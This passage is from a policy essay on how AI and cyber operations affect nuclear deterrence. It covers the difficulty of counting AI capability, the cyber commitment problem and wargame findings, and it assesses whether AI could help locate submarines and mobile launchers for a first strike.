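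Civilian use makes some technologies harder to monitor than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how easily an observer can tell military versions from civilian ones and how much the civilian economy uses them. States need more intrusive monitoring to catch violations when the two versions look alike, but such monitoring exposes commercial secrets when industry relies on the technology. Military missiles are fairly easy to identify and have little civilian use, while military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, which is widely used. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, observe that the same model can write a legal brief and then fraudulent emails a few hours later, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code,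 a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. Because the group used an American tool, a count of China's own AI models would have missed this capability.

Theft can spread an exploit without changing the original owner's inventory. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations recalled that the US National Security Agency lost many of its cyber weapons to a group called the Shadow Brokers, and that North Korea then used them in the WannaCry attacks, which hit American allies. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, spent three years stealing software and sold it to a Russian broker. The software included at least eight exploit components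 meant only for the US government and selected allies. The contractor still had all its files after the theft, whereas it would have had eight fewer missiles if Williams had stolen eight missiles. The broker's customers, who included the Russian government, could have had the same files.

Flight tests gave both superpowers a fair idea of how likely a warhead was to destroy a silo. A cyberattacker can rehearse an exploit on a replica of the target's network, but the replica may be wrong or out of date. Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* quotes a warning from *The Age of AI* that even the states that build an AI weapon may not know exactly how powerful it is or what it will do. Spying on those states is therefore of limited help, because they may have no reliable estimate themselves.

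An exploit also depends on a flaw that the defender might fix at any time. Suppose a state has 20 exploits, each for a different flaw, and defenders fix 10 per cent of the remaining flaws every month. After a year the state can expect to have

20 × 0.9^12 ≈ 5.6

working exploits. Making a hundred copies of each would not help, because fixing one flaw disables every copy. Real flaws last for much less predictable periods. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and Dodge and Hochberg note that the oldest had been there for 27 years. A model like this can help attackers to replace lost exploits and defenders to eliminate them, so an outsider's estimate of the stock could easily be too high or too low.

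New START's twice-yearly declarations were useful because missile forces change slowly. *AI chips*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the growth of AI computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, capacity would grow by about 60 per cent between declarations. Companies can also install a better model on the same chips overnight, without changing the chip count.

Governments own their nuclear missiles, but five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A rival has to guess how much of this the US government could use in a war, and the US government may not know either. Cyber weapons have many possible owners because they are, as Sanger writes in *The Perfect Weapon*, "so cheap to develop and so easy to hide" that small powers want them as much as large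 ones do.

### What analysts can measure

AI does depend on physical equipment. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that somebody has to make, ship, power and cool. War on the Rocks places the most advanced computing between nuclear weapons and biotechnology, where one fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a world total of 17.1 million.

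China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on how analysts count it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that since 2022 about 10 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips made there, and 72 per cent in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts by ownership and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. An earlier Epoch AI count of known computing clusters put China's share at 15 per cent in May 2025. The dates differ, but most of the threefold range probably comes from differences in what was counted.

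Counting smuggled chips adds a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines court cases and press investigations with assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. It estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. The top of that range is more than five times the bottom, a wider spread than in the American forecasts behind the missile gap.

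ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two other approaches. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud services, and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needed and got 2.8 million. The second method involved a lot of guessing, so the close match gives only limited support to either figure.

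Satellite photographs can help analysts estimate the computing power of data centres, the buildings that hold the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia run by the Chinese company Huawei. Analysts estimated the site's power use from its cooling equipment, then used company disclosures and the likely types of chip to estimate its computing power. Moving fans, water vapour and parked cars helped them tell which buildings were operating. By August 2026 they put the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If the chips were twice as efficient as the analysts assumed, the same power would support 162,000 H100-equivalents. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese AI computing as minimums, because some systems are probably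 missing from the data.

Even a perfect count of chips would be a poor guide to military strength. Epoch AI points out that the companies building the leading models probably do not hold most AI computing power, and satellites cannot show whether a data centre is being used to plan air strikes or recommend videos. Chinese customers can also legally rent many chips in other countries, so a map of data centres does not show who is using them. Rated speed can overstate or understate what chips can do. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and full of bugs, which makes the chips less useful than their specifications suggest. The world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in the year that raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The growth in agent capacity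 matters more to a state that wants thousands of agents looking for flaws in enemy networks.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, measure ability more directly than size does, and their scores have become less closely tied to size. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Either small models can now do much of what large ones do, or these tests fail to detect the difference. In both cases, a rival who knew only a model's size would know little about its ability.

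Analysts also use benchmarks to express a country's lead in months. If a Chinese model in September matches the score that an American model reached in March, the lag is six months. This comparison usually covers only models that outsiders can test, so it can miss capabilities that a developer already has. Mythos Preview, for example, found thousands of software flaws before Anthropic released it. The importance of a six-month lag also depends on the conflict. It might matter a great deal in cyber operations, if the leader used the time to break into networks and stay there, but hardly at all in a war that depended on the supply of artillery shells.

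None of these measures shows whether an army is using a model or has trained its officers to work with it. Kissinger made a similar point in his 2021 lecture, saying that a technological edge was not decisive unless its owner could explain what it was for.

### Is counting AI a category error?

Dodge and Hochberg think the search for a better measure is misguided. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, in July 2026, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. They see AI as a general-purpose capability, closer to an industrial base than to an arsenal. States compete over chips, factories, engineers and electricity, which no inspector can cap. They conclude that the United States should refuse AI arms control and deny China the inputs. According to a closing note, Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote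 most of the section containing this argument, and the authors edited it.

They are right that a warhead has one purpose and an AI model has thousands, so a limit on AI would restrict hospitals and banks as well as armies. Their examples are less convincing. They say both the American and the Chinese AI plans of July 2025 make the error, yet by their own account Washington had committed to winning a race and removed earlier rules to go faster. Kissinger and Allison do not fit the description well either, because they denied that AI was countable and proposed talks, safety tests and an international agency instead of numerical limits.

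Dodge and Hochberg's policy also requires some counting. Export controls limit how many advanced chips China can obtain, and officials can enforce them only if they know where the chips go. Dodge and Hochberg admit that enforcement is leaky, citing a case in Singapore in which prosecutors charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips. A treaty is likely to be harder to enforce than export controls, because it needs the cooperation of the rival rather than that of sellers and allies, but this difference doesn't make chips uncountable.

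Chyba had made a more limited version of the objection in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*. He thought that formal arms control was technically possible for some new technologies, but hard to apply to broad enabling technologies because states could not effectively verify compliance. This leaves room for limits on particular weapons that use AI. For example, two governments could agree to cap their armed drones and count the aircraft without knowing how good the software was.

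## Does a hidden capability make nuclear war more likely?

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on how it would end can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If they expect different outcomes, they may fail to reach one. Political scientists call this the bargaining model of war. It implies that secret strength is dangerous, because a state that is stronger than it looks will demand more than its rival thinks it must concede. A state can usually reveal its strength, but if its advantage is secret access to the rival's nuclear command network, the rival would then learn what to repair.

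*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) builds a theory of nuclear crises on this problem. It starts from the fact that a state loses little by displaying its nuclear weapons. An enemy that studies a new tank may find a way to defeat it, but studying a long-range missile does little to protect a city from it. The Soviet government even paraded its missiles through Red Square, although it kept most other military matters secret. Each superpower therefore had a fair idea of how destructive a war would be.

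Cyber operations lose their value when the target learns about them. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. A threat to use such a weapon has to be detailed to be convincing, but the details let the target defend itself. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, because the target cannot credibly promise to leave its defences alone after hearing the secret. They compare it to Pearl Harbor, where Japan could not prove beforehand that it was able to attack the American fleet, since the Americans would then have dispersed the ships.

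### Why the attacker stays silent

Gartzke and Lindsay do not put numbers on their argument, but a simple case shows how it works. Suppose an attacker wants a territory worth 10, an attack would win it, and nuclear retaliation would cost the attacker 100. If p is the probability of retaliation, the attacker can expect

10 − 100p

so an attack pays only if p is below 10 per cent. The defender believes that its forces are intact and puts p at 90 per cent. By its reckoning an attack would cost the attacker 80, so it stands firm and assumes that the attacker will back down. The attacker has secretly disabled most of the defender's force and puts p at 5 per cent. It expects to gain 5, so it attacks.

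Both sides would have done better with a deal, but the defender sees no reason to offer anything. If the defender gave up territory worth 6, the attacker would get more than it expects from war, and the defender would keep 4 instead of losing everything.

The attacker could reveal the intrusion to change the defender's mind. The defender would then try to repair the fault, and if the repair succeeded, p would return to 90 per cent and the attacker would have to give up. Let r be the chance that the repair succeeds in time. Revealing the intrusion is worth (1 − r) × 6 to the attacker, and attacking at once is worth 5, so revealing is better only if r is below about 17 per cent. Even if the defender would surrender the whole territory, r would have to be below 50 per cent. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the defender could also go back on any deal once it had repaired its network.

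A careful defender might allow for an intrusion it hasn't found. Suppose the territory is worth 10 to it, and in a war it would lose 100 as well as the territory. It would then do better to surrender the territory if it thought the chance of a hidden intrusion was above about 9 per cent (10/110). But if it always gave way at that level of suspicion, rivals with no intrusion could win territory by acting confident. It has to refuse some demands, and it cannot reliably tell which ones are bluffs. Gartzke and Lindsay think allies make this worse, because a country that relies on a protector's weapons may take risks it would avoid if it knew the weapons might not work.

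### When the target finds the intruder

Gartzke and Lindsay consider undetected intrusions more dangerous than detected ones. A target that discovers an intrusion learns that it is weaker than it thought, and may then compromise. Earlier writers had worried mainly about detected intrusions, since a government that expects to lose its weapons may use them first. The table summarises the outcomes Gartzke and Lindsay expect in a crisis.

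| | No real intrusion | Real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Target notices nothing** | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| **Target thinks it has found an intrusion but cannot remove it** | Rival can bluff, or target may strike early | Rival can extract concessions, or target may strike early |
| **Target thinks it has removed an intrusion** | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

They expect the most danger between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. American hackers are more likely than most to break into an opponent's networks, and North Korea is less likely than most to notice but has often been willing to risk war. The United States and China are also a dangerous pair. The United States and Russia are safer because each is good at defending its networks.

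This ranking is deduced from the theory, because the relevant capabilities are secret. Gartzke and Lindsay also think cyber operations only slightly raise a risk that is already tiny. Lindsay (2019) stressed how hard it is to get into a nuclear command network from a distance and control it unnoticed. If few states can do this, the case in which the attacker rightly puts p at 5 per cent will be rare. But an attacker that wrongly believes it has succeeded could still start a war.

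### Which secrets states reveal

Brendan Green and Austin Long, who had studied the secret American hunt for Soviet submarines, questioned the assumption that states always hide such capabilities. Their paper, *Conceal or Reveal?*, argues that a state in a long peacetime competition is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and if the adversary might be unable to counter it. The first condition reduces what the state loses if the adversary does find a counter, and the second means that r is low.

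Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), gives Cold War examples. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses it exploited, and the United States could not easily have replaced it, so Washington had good reason to keep it secret. Washington also hid its ability to track Soviet submarines, but a spy ring eventually revealed it to Moscow, and the United States needed years to recover part of that ability.

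Washington made the opposite choice in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. It released recordings of Soviet air defence radio to show that Moscow was lying about the shootdown. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

A state can also reveal what a weapon does but hide how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft existed but fed it false technical information. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter the aircraft. This shows that the way the aircraft worked stayed secret, but not that the disclosure made Soviet leaders more cautious.

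A state with access to a rival's nuclear command network has reason to hide it, because the access is hard to replace and the rival may be able to close it quickly. AI could change this if it makes exploits easy to replace, since a state might then reveal one to prove that it has others. That proof would be more convincing for ordinary software than for an isolated military network, where finding another flaw does not guarantee another way in.

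Secrecy also affects what leaders know about their own side. Green and Long describe how American officials without the right clearances had to take claims about secret weapons on trust in war games, and one participant called such weapons "magic pixie dust". A president deciding whether to attack might therefore rely on advisers who have never seen the evidence behind the 5 per cent.

### Why doubt might prevent an attack

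The attacker in the worked example trusts its own estimate. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a probability c that its exploit will work, leaving a 5 per cent chance of retaliation, and that otherwise the chance of retaliation is 90 per cent. Then

p = 0.05c + 0.9(1 − c)

and p is below 10 per cent only if c is above 94 per cent. An attacker that is 80 per cent sure of its exploit faces a 22 per cent chance of retaliation and expects to lose 12. It should hold back, even though the exploit will probably work.

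Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, argues that AI leaves the foundation of deterrence intact because an attacker, however good its technology, can never be certain that a first strike would prevent all retaliation.

This argument is weaker in a severe crisis, because the defender may strike even if the attacker holds back. If the attacker thinks there is a probability w that the defender is about to strike, causing a loss of 100, then waiting has an expected loss of 100w. Attacking has an expected loss of 12, so it becomes the better choice once w is above 12 per cent. A doubtful exploit that nobody would use in a calm year may look worth trying when war seems close. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and the exploit adds to the temptation to strike first.

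### Geist's fog-of-war machines

In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist makes a broader case that opacity could protect nuclear forces. He doubts that AI will combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors into a picture so complete that nothing can hide, as many strategists expect. Lin (2025) sets out two reasons for Geist's doubt in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book.

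One problem is that the data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. An analyst therefore needs some theory of which reports to ignore, and cannot get it from more data of the same doubtful quality.

The other reason, from computer science, is that extra data adds to the work of finding the right interpretation of a battlefield, even though it can rule out some interpretations. If 30 trucks might each be a missile launcher or a decoy, there are more than a billion combinations (2^30), and each additional truck doubles the number. A computer can avoid this if it can judge each truck separately, but not if the evidence about one truck depends on what the others are.

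Lin notes that such results describe the worst case and real battlefields may be easier. Computers can also find approximate answers much faster than perfect ones. That would help with many military tasks, but a first strike has to destroy almost everything. If a search method is only guaranteed to find half as many launchers as the best possible search, the launchers it misses could be more than enough for retaliation.

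Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding. A defender knows its own missiles and can test decoys against them in simulations, while an attacker has to guess what it will face. In another review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) describes Geist's "fog-of-war machines" as combinations of deepfakes, false signals and radar deception. Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate the behaviour of missile submarines, and notes that Russia and Ukraine have each used many decoys to make the other waste ammunition.

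Deception has the same problem as the secret intrusion, however. Suppose a defender's decoys are so good that the attacker does not suspect them. The attacker may put the chance of retaliation at 5 per cent when it is really 90, attack, and lose 80. The decoys would save the defender's missiles but fail to prevent the war. To deter an attack, the defender has to convince the attacker that some launchers may be fake, without showing which ones. This is easier than revealing an exploit, because an attacker that knows decoys exist still has to identify each one.

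The tools that hide missiles can also confuse the people who control the missiles. Modern War Institute warns of deepfakes that imitate individuals in a nuclear chain of command. Geist accepts that a world full of deception does not fit the usual Western idea of strategic stability, but he thinks the consequences are far from obvious. In an earlier RAND report from 2018, quoted by Sethi, he and Andrew Lohn warned that AI might be destabilising because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty". The two positions are compatible if the effect depends on what a government is uncertain about.

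### Doubting the weapon and doubting the deterrent

A government has a reason not to attack if it doubts that its own weapon will work. But if it doubts that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, or receive the order to retaliate, it has a reason to reduce that risk. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) examined both situations in a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams.

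Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. Some teams had an exploit that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Some learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, some were in both positions and some in neither. The researchers described both exploits in nearly identical words, saying that each had a high probability of success but would last for an unknown time. In the more serious of two scenarios, the neighbour had invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

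The teams with an exploit took the greatest risks. In the serious scenario, 21 per cent of the 24 teams that had only an exploit used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of the 26 teams that had both an exploit and a vulnerability. None of the 47 teams without an exploit did. Only about eight teams used nuclear weapons, but if exploits had made no difference, the chance that all eight had one would be below 1 per cent.

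Doubt about the weapon restrained few players. Among teams that had an exploit and no vulnerability, 45 per cent used it in the milder scenario and 82 per cent in the serious one. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the serious scenario. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce campaign, 39 included a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command. These players were surer of the exploit than its description justified, so the theory that an unsure attacker will hesitate may still be correct.

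Vulnerable teams did not strike first out of fear for their own forces. Among players whose team had a vulnerability and no exploit, 60 per cent in the milder scenario and 48 per cent in the serious one said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. But some teams automated the decision to launch or delegated it to lower commanders. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war.

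These results offer only limited reassurance about vulnerability. The vulnerable teams knew about the exploit against them, so their restraint fits Gartzke and Lindsay's prediction that a target may compromise if it discovers an intrusion. In the case Gartzke and Lindsay consider most dangerous, the target doesn't know about the exploit. The teams also played against a written scenario rather than a live opponent, so nobody had to decide how to react when a rival raised its nuclear alert. And the researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be.

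### How governments respond to a doubtful deterrent

The players had about three hours to consider their doubts, but governments have years to act on such doubts. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists launch on warning, pre-emption and delegated launch authority among the likely responses. Modern War Institute adds arms racing and more aggressive spying, although it thinks uncertainty could also weaken the incentive to strike first.

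These measures solve different problems. Suppose a state thought it had a 90 per cent chance of being able to retaliate, but now believes there is a 30 per cent chance that an intruder could shut down its command network. Its estimate falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. Building more missiles would help if the state feared losing launchers, but not if every missile waits for an order from the same network. Launch on warning fails if the intruder has already blocked the order, and it makes the state more dependent on sensors that the intruder may have tampered with.

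Delegating launch authority lets a state retaliate even if its network is broken, but it also increases the number of people who can start a war. If 20 commanders can each launch without an order, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so by mistake in a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 2 per cent (1 − 0.999^20). The state runs this risk in every crisis, whether or not anyone has broken into its network. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) similarly expects states confident of their ability to retaliate to take fewer dangerous risks with AI.

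A rival may misread these precautions. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that AI will probably be destabilising overall, partly because governments mean different things by deterrence. Russian doctrine treats deterrence as military and non-military pressure applied continuously, in peace and war. Western analysts, or software trained on Western assumptions, might therefore mistake a Russian warning for preparation to attack. Her evidence comes from doctrine and official statements, which can show how such a mistake might happen but not how likely it is.

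Some measures make the attacker less confident and the defender more confident. Schneider and her colleagues recommend command networks with more separate routes and fewer central hubs, so that no single exploit could disable them. If an intruder has a 30 per cent chance of blocking each of three independent routes, it has a 2.7 per cent chance of blocking all three (0.3^3), and the defender has less reason to delegate. Gartzke and Lindsay add that this resilience deters only if the state advertises it. The state would need to convince its rival that the routes exist without revealing enough about them to help an attack.

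## Could AI help to find and destroy a nuclear force before it is used?

A state that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy the rival's missile silos, submarines and mobile launchers at nearly the same time, and then intercept any missiles that survived and were launched. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that technology was making this easier, because accurate warheads can destroy hardened silos and better sensors can find hidden submarines and launchers.

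In "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance in 2017. If an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 100 silos, about 83 would survive at the 1985 rate and about four at the 2017 rate.

Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. The distance at which a blast can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of the yield, so a warhead that lands half as far from the silo needs only an eighth of the yield. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, draws on Lieber and Press in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* He writes that 5 kilotons would be enough to destroy a silo with a missile that typically misses by 50 metres, an accuracy that some short- and medium-range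 missiles have already achieved, and that 0.3 kilotons would be enough for one that lands within 10 to 15 metres.

A 1986 study estimated that half-megaton explosions on American silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people immediately and 2.2 to 14.9 million through fallout. Pimpale thinks that a strike with very small warheads might kill tens of thousands, which could make leaders more willing to consider it.

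These gains in accuracy did not depend on AI. AI could matter more for finding submarines and mobile launchers, and for shooting down the missiles that survive.

### Submarines

Submarines are hard to find partly because seawater blocks radar, so navies search mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the water distorts it, and modern submarines make very little noise compared with the sea around them. Submarines are so hard to detect, even for other submarines, that they sometimes collide.

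Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, assessed AI's possible effects in the Foreign Affairs article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) and a later interview with 80,000 Hours. An AI system could combine faint evidence from thousands of sensors and find patterns that human analysts would miss. Underwater drones could extend the search. But every kind of sensor has physical limits that software can only partly make up for.

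| Sensor | What it detects | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar | Noise from the submarine | Background noise hides quiet submarines |
| Active sonar | Echoes from the hull | Range of roughly 50–100 km; reveals the searcher |
| Magnetic detector | The steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field | A few hundred metres for ordinary detectors; about 6 km for an advanced Chinese one |
| Satellite radar | The wake at the surface | Works poorly if the submarine is deep or slow |
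| Satellite laser | Light reflected from the hull | Depth of about 200 metres; cloud and sea ice block it |

A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector has to become eight times as sensitive to double its range. A detector with a range of 6 kilometres covers at most 113 square kilometres. It would take about 230,000 such detectors to watch ten million square miles (about 26 million square kilometres) of ocean, which is only part of the area open to American submarines. Magnetic detectors are therefore most useful to a navy that already knows roughly where to look.

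Pimpale also considers detecting submarines by the neutrinos their reactors emit, which no shielding can block. The Super-Kamiokande neutrino detector in Japan contains about 50,000 tons of water, and nobody knows whether the far smaller detectors he has in mind are physically possible.

Underwater drones have trouble with power and communication. Small ones run out of energy quickly, diesel engines are noisy, and a drone that reports its position by radio or sound may reveal itself. Horowitz points out that tracking even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would require so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

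The hiding side can also respond by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jamming or sabotaging sensors, and sending its submarines past friendly warships that can spot anything following them. American missile submarines scatter across the Atlantic and Pacific, so China would need to search the open ocean for them. Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", waters near home that their own navies defend, so the United States would have a smaller area to search but would face hostile ships and aircraft there.

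The American hunt for Soviet submarines shows that one navy can keep the ability to track another's submarines for years. The United States laid underwater microphones between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where Soviet submarines had to pass to get within range of American cities. The Soviets built longer-range missiles and moved their patrols closer to home, but the Americans adapted and were still tracking many of the submarines in the mid-1980s. The United States has probably lost this ability since. A retired US Navy intelligence officer said in 2018 that the navy could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines in a crisis, and Russian ones are quieter.

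Lieber and Press expected better sensors, data analysis and drones to favour the searcher. Tom Stefanick, who examined these technologies in more depth in 2025, concluded that they would help the hiding side more, and that missile submarines would probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about technology in general, but argues that a country with a large AI lead could get years ahead of its rival. He and Stefanick therefore disagree mainly about how evenly the two sides would advance.

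### Mobile launchers

Mobile launchers can hide under bridges, in tunnels or beneath camouflage netting, and move at night or under cloud. These tactics protect them only when they are on the road. According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime and disperse them in a crisis. In a surprise attack, the garrisons would be fixed targets without the concrete protection of silos.

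AI is better suited to finding missile trucks than submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training software to recognise them. The software can't confirm every sighting, but it can greatly reduce the area analysts have to search. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and even commercial ones can now pick out a moving truck. They pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of a continuous tracking network in 2028.

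Even a correct sighting goes out of date. Horowitz notes that the launcher will have moved by the time someone sends its location to a weapon and the weapon arrives. If the whole process takes half an hour and the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the circle is more than twice as large. Roads and terrain make the real area smaller, and cutting the whole process to ten minutes would shrink it to a ninth. The attacker could also try to track the launcher continuously and redirect the weapon in flight, but Horowitz thinks such plans rely heavily on uncertain technologies.

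Many of the countermeasures are cheap. Thomas MacDonald described several in *Tracking Mobile Missiles* (2025), including decoys, radar jammers and driving only when no satellite is overhead. Mountains also block radar. Pimpale adds that metal mesh over a road can block radar, and cloth over the mesh can block cameras. If a country had 100 launchers and nine decoys for each, an attacker that could not tell them apart would need at least 1,000 warheads to target every launcher, more than half the number the United States has deployed.

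Pimpale expects the attacker to respond with new sensors, such as lasers that detect exhaust fumes, and the defender to respond with sealed tunnels or electric trucks. Eventually the defender would have something like the shelter networks that the United States considered and rejected for its MX missile in the 1980s. Many launchers might survive, but the force would no longer be cheap or able to use ordinary roads.

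### The chance of finding everything

A first strike has to succeed against many targets at once, and small chances of failure add up. If an attacker has the same probability p of finding each of N targets, and the results are independent, its chance of finding them all is

p^N

Suppose the rival has 10 submarines at sea and the attacker is 95 per cent likely to find each one. Its chance of finding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If the rival also has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker is 99 per cent likely to find each of those, the chance of complete success is

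0.95^10 × 0.99^100 ≈ 0.60 × 0.37 ≈ 0.22

The attacker would miss at least one target 78 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of finding all 110, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one, and it would still have to destroy them.

On average, however, this attacker misses only half a submarine and one launcher, so it finds almost 99 per cent of the targets. Whether that is a failure depends on how much retaliation its leaders would accept, and Jervis and the supporters of damage limiting disagree about that.

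The assumption of independence can also be badly wrong. Suppose a new sensor detects every submarine on 95 per cent of days and none on the other 5 per cent, when sea conditions are unsuitable. The chance of finding any particular submarine is still 95 per cent, but the chance of finding all ten is also 95 per cent, rather than the 60 per cent it would be if the detections were independent. A single breakthrough could therefore help an attacker much more than multiplying the individual chances would suggest. An attacker that knew when its sensor was working could also wait for such a day.

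A shared weakness has the opposite effect. If c is the probability that the rival has no countermeasure that defeats the whole system, the chance of complete success becomes

c × p^N

When c is 90 per cent, even perfect sensors cannot raise the total above 90 per cent. In the remaining cases the attacker might miss the entire submarine force, which would almost never happen if the errors were independent. The attacker has no good way to measure c, because it can't rehearse the attack against its rival's real forces. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon, and whether he would risk the country on that claim.

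### Missile defence

An attacker with good missile defences could still succeed after missing a few targets, because it would have three chances to stop each surviving missile. The boost phase, when the rocket is still burning, is easy to see but lasts less than three minutes for modern solid-fuel missiles. In the long midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space, often among decoys that look the same to sensors. In the terminal phase, the atmosphere slows the light decoys and exposes the warheads, but only about 30 seconds remain.

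The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for midcourse defence against intercontinental missiles. Pimpale puts each one's chance of destroying a warhead at 55 per cent. Four interceptors fired at a single warhead would stop it about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.45^4). At four per warhead, the whole stock could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. A single Russian submarine can launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. The 96 per cent figure is too high if all four interceptors might chase the same decoy.

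AI could help missile defences by predicting flight paths, telling warheads from decoys and designing cheaper interceptors. Winter-Levy points out that software for recognising decoys needs reliable data about them, and that rivals can hide their decoys or mislead anyone watching their missile tests. They can also attack from unexpected directions or use weapons that avoid the defences, such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo. Independent observers have not confirmed that Poseidon works as Russia says.

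The history of missile defence gives little reason for optimism. According to War on the Rocks, the United States has spent more than $500 billion on it over seven decades without showing that it could stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a shield against missile attacks from any country, including Russia and China. The project, now called Golden Dome, has started with a more limited goal. Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the plan that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the project, set out in a September speech. The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems to defend against a surprise attack on American leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state. The second, due by 2035, is meant to add directed-energy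 weapons such as lasers, along with better sensors and communications.

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The estimates differ partly because they cover different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on the design of its system.

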